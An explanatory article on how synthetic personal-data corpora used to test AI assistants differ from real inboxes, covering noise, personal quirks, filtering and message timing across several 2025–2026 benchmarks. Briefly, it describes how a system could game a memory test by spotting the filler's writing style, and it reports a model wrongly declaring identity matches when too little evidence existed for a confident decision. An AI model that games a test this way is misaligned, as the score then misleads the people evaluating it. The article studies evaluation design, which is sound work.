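# The gap between synthetic and real personal data in tests of AI assistants: noise, individual peculiarity and redacted logs

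## Why assistants are tested on invented people

An AI assistant that can read someone's email, calendar, messages and files can look up a booking reference, find two appointments that clash, or reply to a plumber. Most such assistants are agents, which are language models that take steps with tools. An agent might search the inbox, open a message or create a calendar entry, then use the result to choose its next step. To test how well it does this, researchers give it a personal-data corpus, a collection of one or more people's records that it can read during the test, and compare its work with a result they already know is correct.

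Most of these tests use invented people. A program or a language model writes their emails and appointments, usually from a persona, which is a written description of the person. The resulting collection is called a synthetic corpus, and each record in it, such as an email or a calendar entry, is called an artifact. Synthetic corpora tend to be cleaner, more regular and more alike than the records real people accumulate, so a good score on one may not carry over to a real inbox. The term synthetic-to-real gap refers to both the difference between the records and the resulting difference in an agent's measured performance. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by adding mess to invented records, by generating records that match statistics from real ones, and by releasing real records with the identifying details removed.

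### One test, from request to score

In *MyPCBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a complete Linux desktop for a single user, Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in the American sitcom *The Office*. The machine runs 17 working imitations of consumer websites, including a bank, a webmail service, a calendar and a food-delivery app, all already logged in. Scott's records include 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 2,526 chat and workplace messages and 1,812 bank transactions. These records were designed to agree with one another. For example, his trip to Philadelphia appears in a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar block, two boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages.

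In one of the 184 tasks, the agent has to work out what Scott usually tips on food delivery, in dollars and as a percentage, because he wants to set a default. No record states the answer, so the agent has to look through enough of his 402 delivery orders to find the pattern and report it. In another, it has to check that his colleague Pam is among his contacts in the chat app and then send her $100, which changes a bank balance. To score either kind of task, the testers need an answer key, which is the known correct answer or end state. Here the key is a rubric of 3 to 13 criteria per task. A second language model reviews the agent's actions and screenshots and passes or fails each criterion, and a task counts as fully solved only if all of them pass. The best of the six models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, fully solved 55.4% of the tasks, and 36% of those that involved seven or more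 apps. Those figures date from June 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

The requests in this test are more realistic than the records. Jang and colleagues sifted 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased requests from the online community around OpenClaw, an assistant for personal computers. They kept the ones they could stage and swapped in names, dates and restaurants from Scott's data, so each request resembles something a real person wanted done. The inbox, however, was filled out by coding agents from the plot of a television series. The models under test were very likely trained on a good deal of text about that series, and may have information about Pam before they open any messages.

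### What stands in the way of a real inbox

Privacy is the reason that test makers give most often. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) invented the fifteen test users in *PersonaBench* because they could find no public collection that pairs people's private documents with the true facts about those people, a gap they attribute to the sensitivity of the documents. The law also restricts the use of real data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data and requires a legal basis for processing it. The owner of an inbox can agree to a test for herself, but not for the several hundred other people whose messages are in it, such as her sister, her accountant or a colleague who once wrote to her about a diagnosis.

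Invented text can still include these third parties. The messages in *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, are synthetic, but they borrow themes and working relationships from the Enron collection, a public archive of one company's mail. The corpus still contains names associated with real people, with email addresses and job roles attached. According to its ethics statement, synthetic content should not be equated with anonymised data, and an archive being public does not settle who may reuse its contents.

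Even if a volunteer and everyone who ever wrote to her agreed, the testers would still lack an answer key. PersonaBench includes the question "What is my sister's favorite movie?" For an invented user, the answer is in a profile that was written before the documents and that the agent never sees. For a real user, someone has to ask the sister, then read years of messages to find out whether they mention the film at all, or two different films. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) used only one fictional user in *iOSWorld*, a phone counterpart to the desktop test, so that they could verify the answers to questions about that user's habits.

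The need for a known answer also shapes the records. *LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated a year of phone records for each of ten invented people and wrote 2,003 questions about them. When the records lacked the information to answer a question, the program generated more records. Only 30 of the questions are unanswerable, all of them deliberately. A real archive may not contain the answer to a question, because people settle a great deal by phone or in person without leaving a record.

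Invented data also makes tests repeatable, which matters most when the agent has to wait for something. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 tasks of this kind, such as telling the user when three more missed calls have come in. One reason it gives for using synthetic environments is that test requests meet no real need, so sending them to live websites would burden those sites and might break their terms of service. The more important reason is that an email due at minute 12 has to arrive then for every model and on every run, and testers can't guarantee that on a live service. With invented records, they can script the events, replay them and reset the databases afterwards. They can also publish everything, because the corpus contains no real photos or names, so other researchers can rerun the test. The agent's mistakes stay within the test environment, whereas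 a message sent to the wrong person from a live account would reach that person.

### A week in the life of Gwen Tabor

Gwen Tabor is an invented example. She is 43, manages a veterinary practice in Leeds, and has a teenage son, Rory, and a sister, Isobel, who lives nearby. In the first week of March she has to meet the practice's accountant, Paul Deane, and send him the payroll figures. The table compares that week as a generator might write it with the same week as it might appear on a real phone.

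| | Tidy week | Realistic week |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Paul Deane, accountant, with phone and email | "Paul Deane" with a dead office number; "Paul Deane" again, email only; "Paul Numbers", his mobile |
| Calendar | "Meeting with Paul Deane (accountant)", Thursday 14:00 | "Accountant", Tuesday 10:00; "Accountant (new time)", Wednesday 16:00; "PD / practice accounts", Thursday 14:00. All three are out of date but still there. Deane moved the meeting three times, and the last move, to Friday 9:30, exists only in a text from "Paul Numbers" |
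| Inbox | 12 emails, all about something. Deane asks for the figures on Monday; Gwen sends them on Tuesday | 143 emails, mostly newsletters, supplier offers and courier notices. Gwen replies to Deane with last year's spreadsheet, then again with "sorry, this one". She marks a message unread until she has dealt with it |
| Notes | "Accountant: bring payroll summary and receipts" | "UT fri – p/roll, the vat thing, ask re" |
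| Chat with Isobel | "I'm meeting Paul, my accountant, on Thursday at 2" | "undertaker moved AGAIN. fri now. can you get Rory" |
| Timing | A few messages every working day between nine and five | Nothing from Monday lunchtime until Wednesday night, then 31 messages in 80 minutes |

If an assistant is asked when Gwen is seeing her accountant and whether he has the figures, two searches of the tidy week show that the appointment is on Thursday at 14:00 and that he has had the figures since Tuesday. In the realistic week, the appointment is on Friday at 9:30, and he has had the figures since her second attempt to send them, on Wednesday night. An assistant that trusts the calendar will wrongly answer Thursday and be able to cite an entry as support. To answer correctly, it must work out that "Paul Numbers" is Paul Deane and believe a text message over a calendar entry because the text is newer.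 Both columns are fictional, so the realistic one illustrates kinds of problems but is not evidence of how often they occur.

### Timing, noise and idiosyncrasy

The two differ partly in when their records arrive. The tidy Gwen writes at an even pace. The other Gwen has two staff off sick, goes silent for more than two days and then clears everything in one sitting, so the wrong spreadsheet and its correction arrive minutes apart among thirty other messages. In synthetic corpora, there is seldom a reason why records arrive when they do. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the target events in SentinelBench fall at random moments within a ten-minute window, and that a language model chose the timing of most of the others. An agent that used these events to learn how often a real inbox changes, and therefore how often to check it, would get the wrong answer.

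A second part is noise, which is material in the records that misleads or does not help with the task. The newsletters, the duplicate contact, the old spreadsheet and the Tuesday appointment that never happened are all noise. Whether something is noise depends on the task. A supplier's offer is noise when the question is about the accountant, but it is the answer when Gwen asks who sells cheaper bandages. Tan and colleagues suspect that most of a real user's data is noise that contains little about the person.

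The rest is idiosyncrasy, meaning whatever is stable within one person's records and unlike other people's. Gwen and her sister call Deane "the Undertaker", which Gwen shortens to "UT" in her notes. She uses her unread messages as a to-do list. Such habits differ from noise, though an outsider could easily confuse the two. A program can add noise by a general rule, known as a noise model, such as "duplicate one contact in twenty" or "leave a tenth of cancelled meetings on the calendar". The rule requires no knowledge of Gwen and would work just as well on her dentist's records, but "UT" in the dentist's notes would be meaningless or mistaken for Utah. An agent can also use what it learns about idiosyncrasy elsewhere in the records. Once it has worked out who the Undertaker is, it can read a year of messages to Isobel more accurately, whereas it can learn little about Gwen from one stale calendar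 entry.

The same artifact can be either noise or an individual peculiarity. One duplicate contact is noise. But if Gwen makes a new contact whenever somebody changes jobs, and keeps the old one to see where they used to work, her duplicates are a habit, and an assistant that merges them destroys a record she uses.

### What the makers of these corpora concede

Few people who build synthetic corpora claim that their data is just like real data. Cheng and colleagues are the frankest about the limits, conceding in LifeBench that invented records fall short of the "complexity, unpredictability, and rich contextual nuances" of actual lives. They name edge cases, rare events and emotional depth as the hardest things to synthesise convincingly. They add that their ten invented people represent only Chinese adults with mobile phones, that people with disabilities or unusual living arrangements may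 be underrepresented, and that both the survey data behind the personas and the language model that wrote the events may have introduced biases.

The paper's own quality check partly supports this concession. Reviewers went through a month of records for five of the ten people and judged at least 96% of the entries reasonable. They found enough variety between people and from day to day, but thought that small quantities such as sleep and diet should fluctuate more and that the people were too stereotypical. Gwen, if generated this way, would do only what is typical of a practice manager. The reviewers used a scoring guide and had no data from real phones for comparison, so the finding is suggestive at best. It is consistent with an admission in *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, that generated conversation histories may lack the variety of writing styles and interaction patterns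 found in real ones.

It is harder to say how much any of this distorts a score. Momha (2025), in *The Synthetic Mirror*, argues that results on synthetic data tend to overstate what a system can do in the world, because agents learn to exploit regularities that exist only in the generated data. This is plausible, but the argument is about synthetic data in general and includes no measurements from real inboxes. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, with mixed results. It used human judgements of 1,983 traits that a system had inferred about 77 users, and found that valid traits were considerably harder to extract from real conversations than from synthetic ones. The system's usual error was to overgeneralise from thin evidence, for instance deciding from one translation request that a user is learning French. But the traits of real users drawn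 at random from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were not necessarily more varied than those in recent synthetic datasets.

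## How synthetic records are generated, and why they come out clean

Most synthetic corpora are built in much the same way. The builders expand a few demographic facts into a persona, add family and friends, and give everyone something to do. A language model then writes the emails, chats and calendar entries, usually one at a time, and some checking follows. Tan and colleagues built PersonaBench, the main example here, in roughly this way. *PersonaTrace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that also produces reminders and wallet passes. Each stage solves a problem for the builders, but nearly every one also removes some of the mess that filled Gwen Tabor's phone.

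### Inventing a person and her friends

PersonaBench begins with an empty template that has slots for demographic facts, preferences and relationships. A model that only fills in this template soon repeats itself, and more so as the number of people grows. Tan and colleagues therefore start each community from one-sentence descriptions sampled from a public collection, such as a historian who studies war crimes, or a middle-aged man in Germany who is fond of chess. PersonaTrace instead draws age, gender, locale and similar attributes from distributions that Wang and colleagues estimated from the 2022 American Community Survey, so the invented population roughly matches the real one in these attributes.

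Matching the census proportions doesn't make individuals peculiar, though, because the census doesn't record most of the ways in which people are peculiar. The model has to supply the other details, and it tends to add ones that fit those already in the description. In PersonaBench, for example, everything about the historian is consistent. He works for the World History Society, his favourite genres include history, philosophy and classic literature, and his hobbies are drawing, painting and bird watching.

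The synthetic personas' friends have a similar problem. Tan and colleagues give the model three sampled people, ask how they might know one another, and let it add more. In their published example, the additions include an easygoing librarian, a sincere and hardworking nurse and a thoughtful student, and none of the seven new descriptions mentions a fault. Another step makes every relationship symmetric, so if a historian lists the librarian as a friend, the librarian lists him too. The PersonaTrace prompt fixes the numbers at five friends, eight coworkers and, for students, ten classmates. A real contact list, by contrast, includes many people the owner met once and some she no longer remembers.

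### Facts first, records second

The sessions in PersonaBench are dated, but they form very little of a continuing story. For each session (one conversation or one exchange with a chatbot), the program picks a single attribute at random from the person's profile and tells the model to write something that subtly discloses it. In one published example, the attribute is a favourite musical artist, Hans Zimmer. A historian and a librarian take strict turns in a chat of thirteen messages. They ask about each other's day and move on to film scores, then the librarian asks for a favourite composer, and the historian names Zimmer in the seventh message.

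In another example, the profile lists a student's type of school as "public university". The student asks a chatbot for help managing time and mentions attending a public university, and the chatbot later refers to "that public university workload". It is hard to imagine a student putting it like that, and the phrase is there because the profile included a field for type of school.

This order of work is probably the most fundamental reason synthetic records come out clean. People write real messages because they want something, such as a lift, a spreadsheet or an apology, and whatever a message reveals about its sender is a by-product. In PersonaBench the personal fact comes first, and the model has to invent a reason for writing a message that reveals it. This process would never produce Gwen's note "UT fri – p/roll, the vat thing, ask re", because the note doesn't express any attribute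 in a profile. The process also guarantees that every fact needed to answer a question appears somewhere in the records.

Several smaller regularities come from the same source:

- Purchase histories avoid listing the same item twice, whereas real people buy the same cat food every three weeks.
- A preference that someone has already mentioned has a less than 1% chance of changing later.
- Conversations average 11.6 messages when every session carries a personal fact, and 11.8 when about 70% of the sessions are small talk that carries none.

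The last figure is only a hint, because an average can hide a wide spread. Still, the mean barely changes when most of the content does, which suggests the model was writing to a standard length.

PersonaBench is still hard. Tan and colleagues tested four models, and even the best, GPT-4o mini, recovered only about half of the correct items when given exactly the sessions that held the answers. They attribute this to how indirectly some sessions convey their facts. Those models are now old, and a newer one would presumably do better. But the difficulty comes from hints deliberately planted in model-written sessions, and practice at reading such hints may not help much with a note like Gwen's.

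PersonaTrace improves on this by generating events for each persona first, then records from those events. The program starts with 100 seed events per persona: the 30 in its store that best fit the profile, 30 at random and 40 new ones. The model adapts the stored events to the persona, then lets them branch into others. Attending a conference, for example, leads to preparing a poster and booking flights, and booking flights leads to a confirmation email and a boarding pass. The process stops when there are more than 300 events or none branch further. Records therefore come from specific events, and several can share one cause, as real records do. Wang and colleagues also tell the model to consider car repairs, medical emergencies and other things going wrong.

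After each expansion, the model checks whether the branch is logically structured and likely to leave digital records, and revises it if not. The loss here is subtler, because much of real life is neither logical nor likely to be recorded, and some real records, like Gwen's Tuesday appointment, are of things that never happened.

### How prompts and models narrow the writing

The prompt for a synthetic email usually sets its length and tone. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a test of whether an agent can find a problem at work that nobody has pointed out to it. Each test case has about 80 emails, calendar events and documents. The prompt for distractor emails, which have nothing to do with the problem, sets a length of 150 to 300 words. Emails that contain evidence should be 200 to 400 words long, sound natural and professional, and have a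 greeting and a sign-off. These lengths are sensible averages, but because they apply to every email, a model that followed the instructions could not write Gwen's three-word "sorry, this one" or the forwarded chain of 3,000 words.

In PersonaTrace, the model outlines each email before writing it. Its instructions are to make the email engaging and well structured, and to use headings and bullet points where they help. It then reviews its draft as an expert on email writing and rewrites it as a "polished, improved version". Hardly anyone outlines, reviews and rewrites an everyday message, such as one about picking up a child.

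Language models would favour typical wording even without such prompts. A model produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates whose probabilities reflect what people usually write in that place. Builders can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. If a word has probability *p*, sampling at temperature *T* raises *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which changes odds of 50 to 1 between a common word and a rare one to about 77 to 1. The effect on any one word is slight, but it favours common words at every draw, over thousands of words.

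Raising the sampling temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the oddities it adds are random and don't recur consistently from record to record. Gwen has called her accountant the Undertaker for years, and a pipeline that writes each record separately will reproduce that habit only if somebody put the nickname in the persona.

### Filters that remove human error

Models make mistakes when they write thousands of records, such as getting a sister's name wrong or putting someone in two cities on the same afternoon. Builders therefore check the output and regenerate what fails, which removes much of the remaining irregularity.

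*LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can work out who someone is from a log of one day's phone use. For each of 1,600 synthetic people, the same model wrote a persona, then an hour-by-hour timeline, then the log. The prompts required the timeline to reflect the person's occupation, for instance with work messages during office hours, and the log to contain exactly three sleep events. The researchers then regenerated any sample with a malformed timeline, contradictory attributes or an implausible sequence of activities.

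An automatic filter for inconsistencies can't distinguish a contradiction introduced by a model from one made by a person. Gwen's calendar, for example, shows three different times for one meeting, all of them wrong. A filter working as intended would reject that calendar, and this would usually be the right decision, because most calendars like that in a synthetic corpus come from a model losing track of what it has already written.

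This selection can be strong. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of drafts contain a human-looking muddle, and that the filter rejects 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Of every 100 drafts, 1 muddled one and 72 tidy ones pass, so the muddled share falls from 10% to about 1.4%. Regenerating the rejected drafts doesn't restore the original share, because the new drafts go through the same filter.

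Some real filters are much stricter. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, report that fewer than 5% of their generated examples passed every check. Their corpus tests whether a chat assistant remembers earlier conversations. So that any failure would be a failure of memory, they kept a question only if small, cheap models could answer it reliably when given the relevant conversations directly. This is a good rule for a memory test, but it excludes anything ambiguous. They also discarded any question that could still be answered after one of its supporting conversations was removed. This excludes redundant evidence, which is common in real archives because people repeat themselves. The date of a wedding may appear in thirty places and be wrong in two of them.

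Alajrami and colleagues concede that their logs may be more coherent, and closer to the persona, than real phone activity. Some of their results fit that. Of the nine models they tested, Ministral-3-14B was the best at describing the owner from the full log, scoring 77.3 out of 100. It still scored 74.0 when they deleted half of the log entries at random. This is what one would expect if nearly every hour of the day had been written to express the same profile, though it isn't proof, because real phone logs are repetitive too. Tan and colleagues list occasional inconsistencies and unrealistic details among PersonaBench's limitations and hope that better generation will reduce them, and nobody in this literature seems to worry about having too few inconsistencies.

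### More varied than Enron, and better written

PersonaBench includes no measurement of how realistic or varied its records are. Wang and colleagues measured theirs against several collections of real email, including the Enron archive, public mailing lists from the World Wide Web Consortium and a private collection. The results were mixed.

| | PersonaTrace | Enron | Private mail | Private mail without spam |
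|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between emails (lower means more varied) | 0.209 | 0.280 | 0.207 | 0.209 |
| Links per email | 0.25 | 0 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Average length | 1,438 | 2,003 | 10,036 | 5,814 |
| Writing quality, as scored by a language model (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 4.07 | not scored | not scored |

The synthetic emails are about as varied as the private ones, as measured by converting each email into a list of numbers that represents its content and averaging the correlation between pairs. Much of this variety comes from the events, since the similarity rose to 0.27 when Wang and colleagues replaced the agents with fixed event types and hand-written templates. However, the measure mostly reflects what a text is about. An email about a dentist and an email about a flight will count as very different even if both are written in the same voice, so the result is weak evidence of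 whether fifty invented people write differently from one another.

Link counts and message lengths are cruder measures, but more informative. The private emails are seven times as long as the synthetic ones, or four times as long with spam excluded, and contain far more links. Much of a modern inbox is generated automatically, including receipts, newsletters, and tracking notices with footers longer than the message. A pipeline designed to write what a person would plausibly send and receive seems to produce too little of this material.

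A second language model rated each email for tone, fluency, coherence, informativeness and engagement. PersonaTrace scored 4.79, while the real emails from Enron scored 4.07. Two of the other synthetic collections in the comparison also outscored Enron. Real email is realistic by definition, so these scores can't be measuring realism, although Wang and colleagues read PersonaTrace's high marks as a sign that its emails are more realistic. The five criteria make it fairly clear that the scores measure good writing. If builders tune their pipelines to raise them, each improvement will move the synthetic emails further from real ones.

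Clean records can still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on PersonaTrace and on each of several rival synthetic collections, then tested it on real email. On questions about Enron emails, PersonaTrace raised the overlap with the reference answers from 0.31 to 0.44, while the best rival reached 0.39. They also report that a retrieval product trained on the data now finds 7 percentage points more of the relevant items in its top ten results. On the private mail, the same training barely helped, raising the overlap from 0.043 to 0.047. They suggest this was partly due to links and other non-language material in those emails, and to weaker reference answers. Records that teach a model something that carries over to real email may still make a poor test, because a test has to resemble the real data it stands for. The private inbox is the closest the study comes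 to such data.

### Finding the evidence by its style

A test corpus needs a few records that contain the answers and many more that don't. If the two kinds come from different sources, an agent may be able to tell them apart without understanding either. Pakhomov and colleagues criticize LongMemEval, an earlier test of chat assistants' memory, for this. Its builders generated the conversations that contain answers but took the filler from other benchmarks. A system could therefore score well by picking out the conversations written in a different style and ignoring the rest, a method that would be useless outside the test. Pakhomov and colleagues did not measure whether any system did this.

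PROBE offers some indirect evidence that the choice of model used to generate a corpus matters. Pasternak and colleagues generated three small versions of their test, each with a different model, and had GPT-5 search all three for the relevant documents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.95 on records generated by GPT-5 mini, 0.88 on those by GPT-4.1 and only 0.56 on those by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may benefit from patterns common to text from OpenAI models, or the relevant documents may just be harder to find in Claude's records. Telling these explanations apart would require running a Claude model on the same three sets, but the published comparison includes only GPT-5. Because the generating model may affect scores, the full benchmark uses several.

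The word limits in PROBE may also leave a cue. If evidence emails run to 400 words and distractors stop at 300, any email over 300 words is evidence. The cue may be weak in practice, because models are bad at keeping to word counts and another prompt adds detail to distractors. Pasternak and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking GPT-5 to solve sample cases from surface patterns alone, and they revised the pipeline until GPT-5 couldn't, but they tested only five cases.

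Pakhomov and colleagues' remedy is to generate evidence and filler by identical methods. This stops a system from telling them apart by style, but it makes the corpus even more uniform. Real inboxes contain dozens of styles, and style is a useful clue in them. Someone looking for a message from her accountant, for example, can skip a courier notice at a glance. If the criticism of LongMemEval holds, the style of its filler shows which dataset a conversation came from, a clue that no real inbox contains. A better remedy would be to use many styles and scatter the evidence among them, but that is much harder to produce than one style throughout.

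### Histories that hold together

Older pipelines often had the opposite problem and produced inconsistent records. A program that invents each field or session separately can give someone a job in Leeds, a commute in Bristol and a sister whose name changes. Two projects from 2026 tried to fix this, one working forward in time and the other backward.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, generate structured facts about 100,000 adults in eight countries, for others to turn into text. Their program first generates a household and its members, then each person's present circumstances, and then their history, working backwards. The last house move has to end at the current address, and the last job change at the current employer. The program excludes impossible combinations but keeps some unlikely ones, such as a person with a doctorate in a non-professional job, or a high earner with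 poor credit.

The records are almost completely consistent. Among the married couples whose partners both appear in the data, all 49,072 links agree in both directions. In the five countries that Selvam and Ghosh checked most fully, all 90,000 people satisfy every rule. Yet the same people narrowly miss the targets for matching real populations on age, education and marital status. The average gap was between 0.074 and 0.089, depending on the country, when the target was at most 0.07. Selvam and Ghosh report these misses and add that their checks test the rules they wrote, not realism.

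*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than PersonaTrace, describes a pipeline called WildAWM that works forwards, creating the contents of a personal computer one day at a time. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, examines the machine as it was at the end of the previous day, plans what the person does next, and writes a program that updates the websites, services and files accordingly. The group saved 640 of these daily states, about 18 per person. One of the resulting tasks is for someone who installs audiovisual equipment. The approval for an order is in a chat, the stock list and the parts list are in separate files, and the shopping password is in a plain text document. Real people have the same bad habit of storing passwords this way, but this one is presumably there because the agent needs to log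 in.

WildAWM is closer to how records really build up than anything in PersonaBench, because each day's files depend on what happened the day before. But it keeps a state only if two separate runs of the program produce exactly the same result, and a second agent then checks that state against the plan for the day. It also uses a library of 83 reusable "skills", such as enrolling in an online course, and each one specifies which records should change and how they must agree. So whenever a simulated person does something, every record that should change does, and the records match. Each day adds about 31 kilobytes to a machine holding some 59 megabytes, which suggests that most of the data is website content that was there from the start and that the person adds little clutter of their own.

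Synthetic records become more realistic when the life they describe is coherent, but less realistic when they match that life too closely. Real lives are coherent in the sense that matters to these programs: Gwen has one sister, and she was in one place on Friday morning. Corpora that got such facts wrong contained errors unlike those people make, and ProfileFoundry and WildAWM clearly improve on them. Real records, however, give an incomplete and partly outdated account of a coherent life. Both projects also make the records agree with the life, and in that respect their output is less like the data on a real phone than a sloppier pipeline's would be.

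A builder who knows what happened to an invented person can remove or spoil some of the records and still know the right answer, which is impossible if the underlying story was muddled to begin with. Selvam and Ghosh ran a small trial of this kind. They gave three models a customer's file and an alert about a named person, and asked whether the customer was that person, with the option of passing the case to a human. With complete files, the models were right at least 95% of the time, and Kimi K2.6 looked as good as the other two. The researchers then cut the histories short, so that the file had too little information to decide and the correct response was to pass the case on. GPT-5.4 did so in 92.5% of these cases and Grok 4.3 in 98%, but Kimi K2.6 did so in only 61% and wrongly declared a match in 38%.

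## When records arrive: bursts, pauses and models of timing

A coherent history establishes what happened to an invented person, but every email and message in the corpus also needs an arrival time. These times can affect what an assistant sees. If it reads the 20 latest messages before it answers, and messages arrive evenly at thirty a day, those 20 cover most of a day. Just after the Wednesday night when Gwen Tabor gets through 31 messages in 80 minutes, they cover only about 50 minutes, and the assistant sees nothing from before the burst.

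Burstiness is the tendency of events to come in clusters separated by long pauses. Physicists studied it in email and phone records years before anyone tested an AI assistant on an inbox. Builders of synthetic corpora have since adopted the physicists' measure of burstiness and some of their models.

### Measuring burstiness from the gaps

The usual measure, *B*, needs only the gaps between consecutive events:

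B = (standard deviation − mean) / (standard deviation + mean)

If six messages are separated by gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 56 minutes, the mean gap is 12 minutes and the population standard deviation is 22, so *B* is (22 − 12)/(22 + 12), or about 0.29. If all five gaps were 12 minutes, the standard deviation would be 0 and *B* would be −1. *B* is 0 for a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate, because the gaps in such a process have a standard deviation equal to their mean. *B* approaches 1 as the standard deviation grows relative to the mean.

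Short sequences cannot reach a *B* of 1. Even if one of five gaps takes up the whole hour, *B* is only 1/3, so the example above is nearly as bursty as five gaps can be. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) gives a corrected version that can reach 1 at any length. It also reports an extreme real case, a Wikipedia editor with about 1.1 million edits and a *B* of 0.914, which means that the standard deviation of the gaps was about 22 times their mean.

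*B* does not depend on the order of the gaps, so Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, measured memory separately, as the correlation between each gap and the next. Earthquakes had both burstiness and memory. Email, phone calls, web browsing and library loans were bursty but had little memory. Despite this low memory, a generator probably needs to do more than draw each gap independently from the right distribution. Karsai and Jo note that the number of events per burst in human communication varies far more than it would if the gaps were independent, a pattern that comparing neighbouring gaps can miss.

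### A month of real computer use

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of real and synthetic timing. It tests whether an agent can tell from someone's screen that they are about to turn to an AI tool, and what for. Volunteers ran a recorder that took a screenshot every second, noted the active application and window title, and started a new event whenever the volunteer switched application. Over a month, this produced 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of use, or roughly one event a minute. About a quarter of them (7,222) involved an AI tool such as DeepSeek or Gemini, most often to look something up.

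The participants were mainly students, from late undergraduates to master's level, in subjects ranging from computer science to translation. The paper does not report the number of participants, so the 500 hours could be 100 each from five people or 10 each from fifty. This makes it hard to tell how much any pattern reflects students in general rather than a few individuals.

To protect privacy, the recording software skipped sensitive applications such as banking and medical ones. A vision-language model (a language model that also processes images) then searched the screenshots for names, phone numbers, card numbers, passwords and faces, and recommended keeping, blurring or deleting each one. Participants reviewed the screenshots it proposed to keep and made the final decision. Fixed rules then caught remaining patterns such as email addresses. The researchers replaced high-risk screenshots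 with written descriptions of the scenes and discarded the original text extracted from the screens. The public release contains de-identified screenshots and event summaries, and only approved researchers can get the raw images.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers represent few professions, regions and languages, that one image a second misses very brief interactions, and that the filtering may bias the data towards less sensitive work. Filtering could also distort the timing, since half an hour removed from a banking application would look like a pause. A separate quality rule discards events shorter than three seconds, which removes some of the quickest switching.

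For the gaps between people's uses of AI tools, *B* was 0.787, so the standard deviation was about 8.4 times the mean. This figure applies only to those gaps and not to all 28,528 events, although the abstract is easy to misread on this point. The long gaps followed a power law with an exponent of 1.50, meaning that the frequency of a gap is proportional to its length raised to the power −1.5. In the range where this holds, about a third as many gaps exceed ten times a given length as exceed the length itself. In a Poisson process, only about one gap in 22,000 is more than ten times the mean.

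For the synthetic version, Tang and colleagues kept the candidate times from the human records and had a language model decide at each one whether to interact. *B* fell to 0.166, and an exponential distribution, which a Poisson process produces, now fitted the gaps better than a power law. They conclude that a language model doesn't naturally reproduce bursty human timing, even when choosing from realistic times.

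### What the training comparison adds

Tang and colleagues also asked whether real records make better training data. They fine-tuned two small models on 741 real examples, and separately on 741 synthetic ones made with another group's method. They measured how often each model correctly judged whether a person needed help at a given moment. LoRA, in the table, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

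| Model and method | No training | Synthetic examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 57.3% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 57.3% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, LoRA | 51.7% | 53.2% | 61.8% |

Training on synthetic examples produced between 15% and 29% of the improvement that training on real ones did. Supervised fine-tuning also raised Llama's score for naming the kind of help needed, from 32.3% to 34.8% with synthetic examples and to 42.1% with real ones. Most of the advantage of real examples came from fewer false alarms. When the fine-tuned Llama proposed to step in, it was wrong about 42% of the time after synthetic training and 29% after real training, while it caught nearly the same share of the cases where help was needed. The best of the larger models that Tang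 and colleagues tested with prompting alone, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 64.4%. All of these models are now old, but the gap between the two training sets is large and appears in all four rows.

Tang and colleagues have shown that training on 741 real examples works better than training on 741 examples from one synthetic method, when the test data come from the same source as the real examples. The paper's introduction encourages readers to attribute this to burstiness, but the design doesn't support that reading. The models received only the previous five minutes of activity, which mostly excluded the long pauses that push *B* up to 0.787. The real training examples also came from the same collection as the test cases, so they presumably shared applications, languages and style of window title. The synthetic examples followed a recipe from a different project and could have differed in all of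 these ways. A test of timing would keep the real examples and alter only their timestamps.

### How much of the pattern is sleep

Sleep alone makes anyone's records look bursty. Suppose Gwen's phone logs 96 events a day, scattered at random over sixteen waking hours, and none during eight hours of sleep. The mean gap is 15 minutes, but the nightly pause raises the standard deviation to about 51 minutes, so *B* is roughly 0.54 even though her waking hours contain no clustering. If the phone logged only 8 events a day in the same pattern, the mean gap would be three hours, the nightly pause would stand out less, and *B* would fall to about 0.13.

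This matters for the comparison in ProAgentBench because *B* would have fallen if the language model had chosen to interact less often than the students. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the model chose to interact, or whether their gaps run across nights or only within working sessions. Matching the number of interactions would have ruled out a difference in frequency as the cause.

They also tried only one way of synthesising the times. If a model judges each moment separately, its yes-or-no decisions will behave much like coin tosses, which don't cluster. A model that first planned the person's day might do better. A few lines of ordinary code would also do better if they drew the gaps from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long gaps are fairly common. The low figure applies to the procedure they tested, and builders of synthetic corpora can choose another.

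### Priorities, rhythms and sessions

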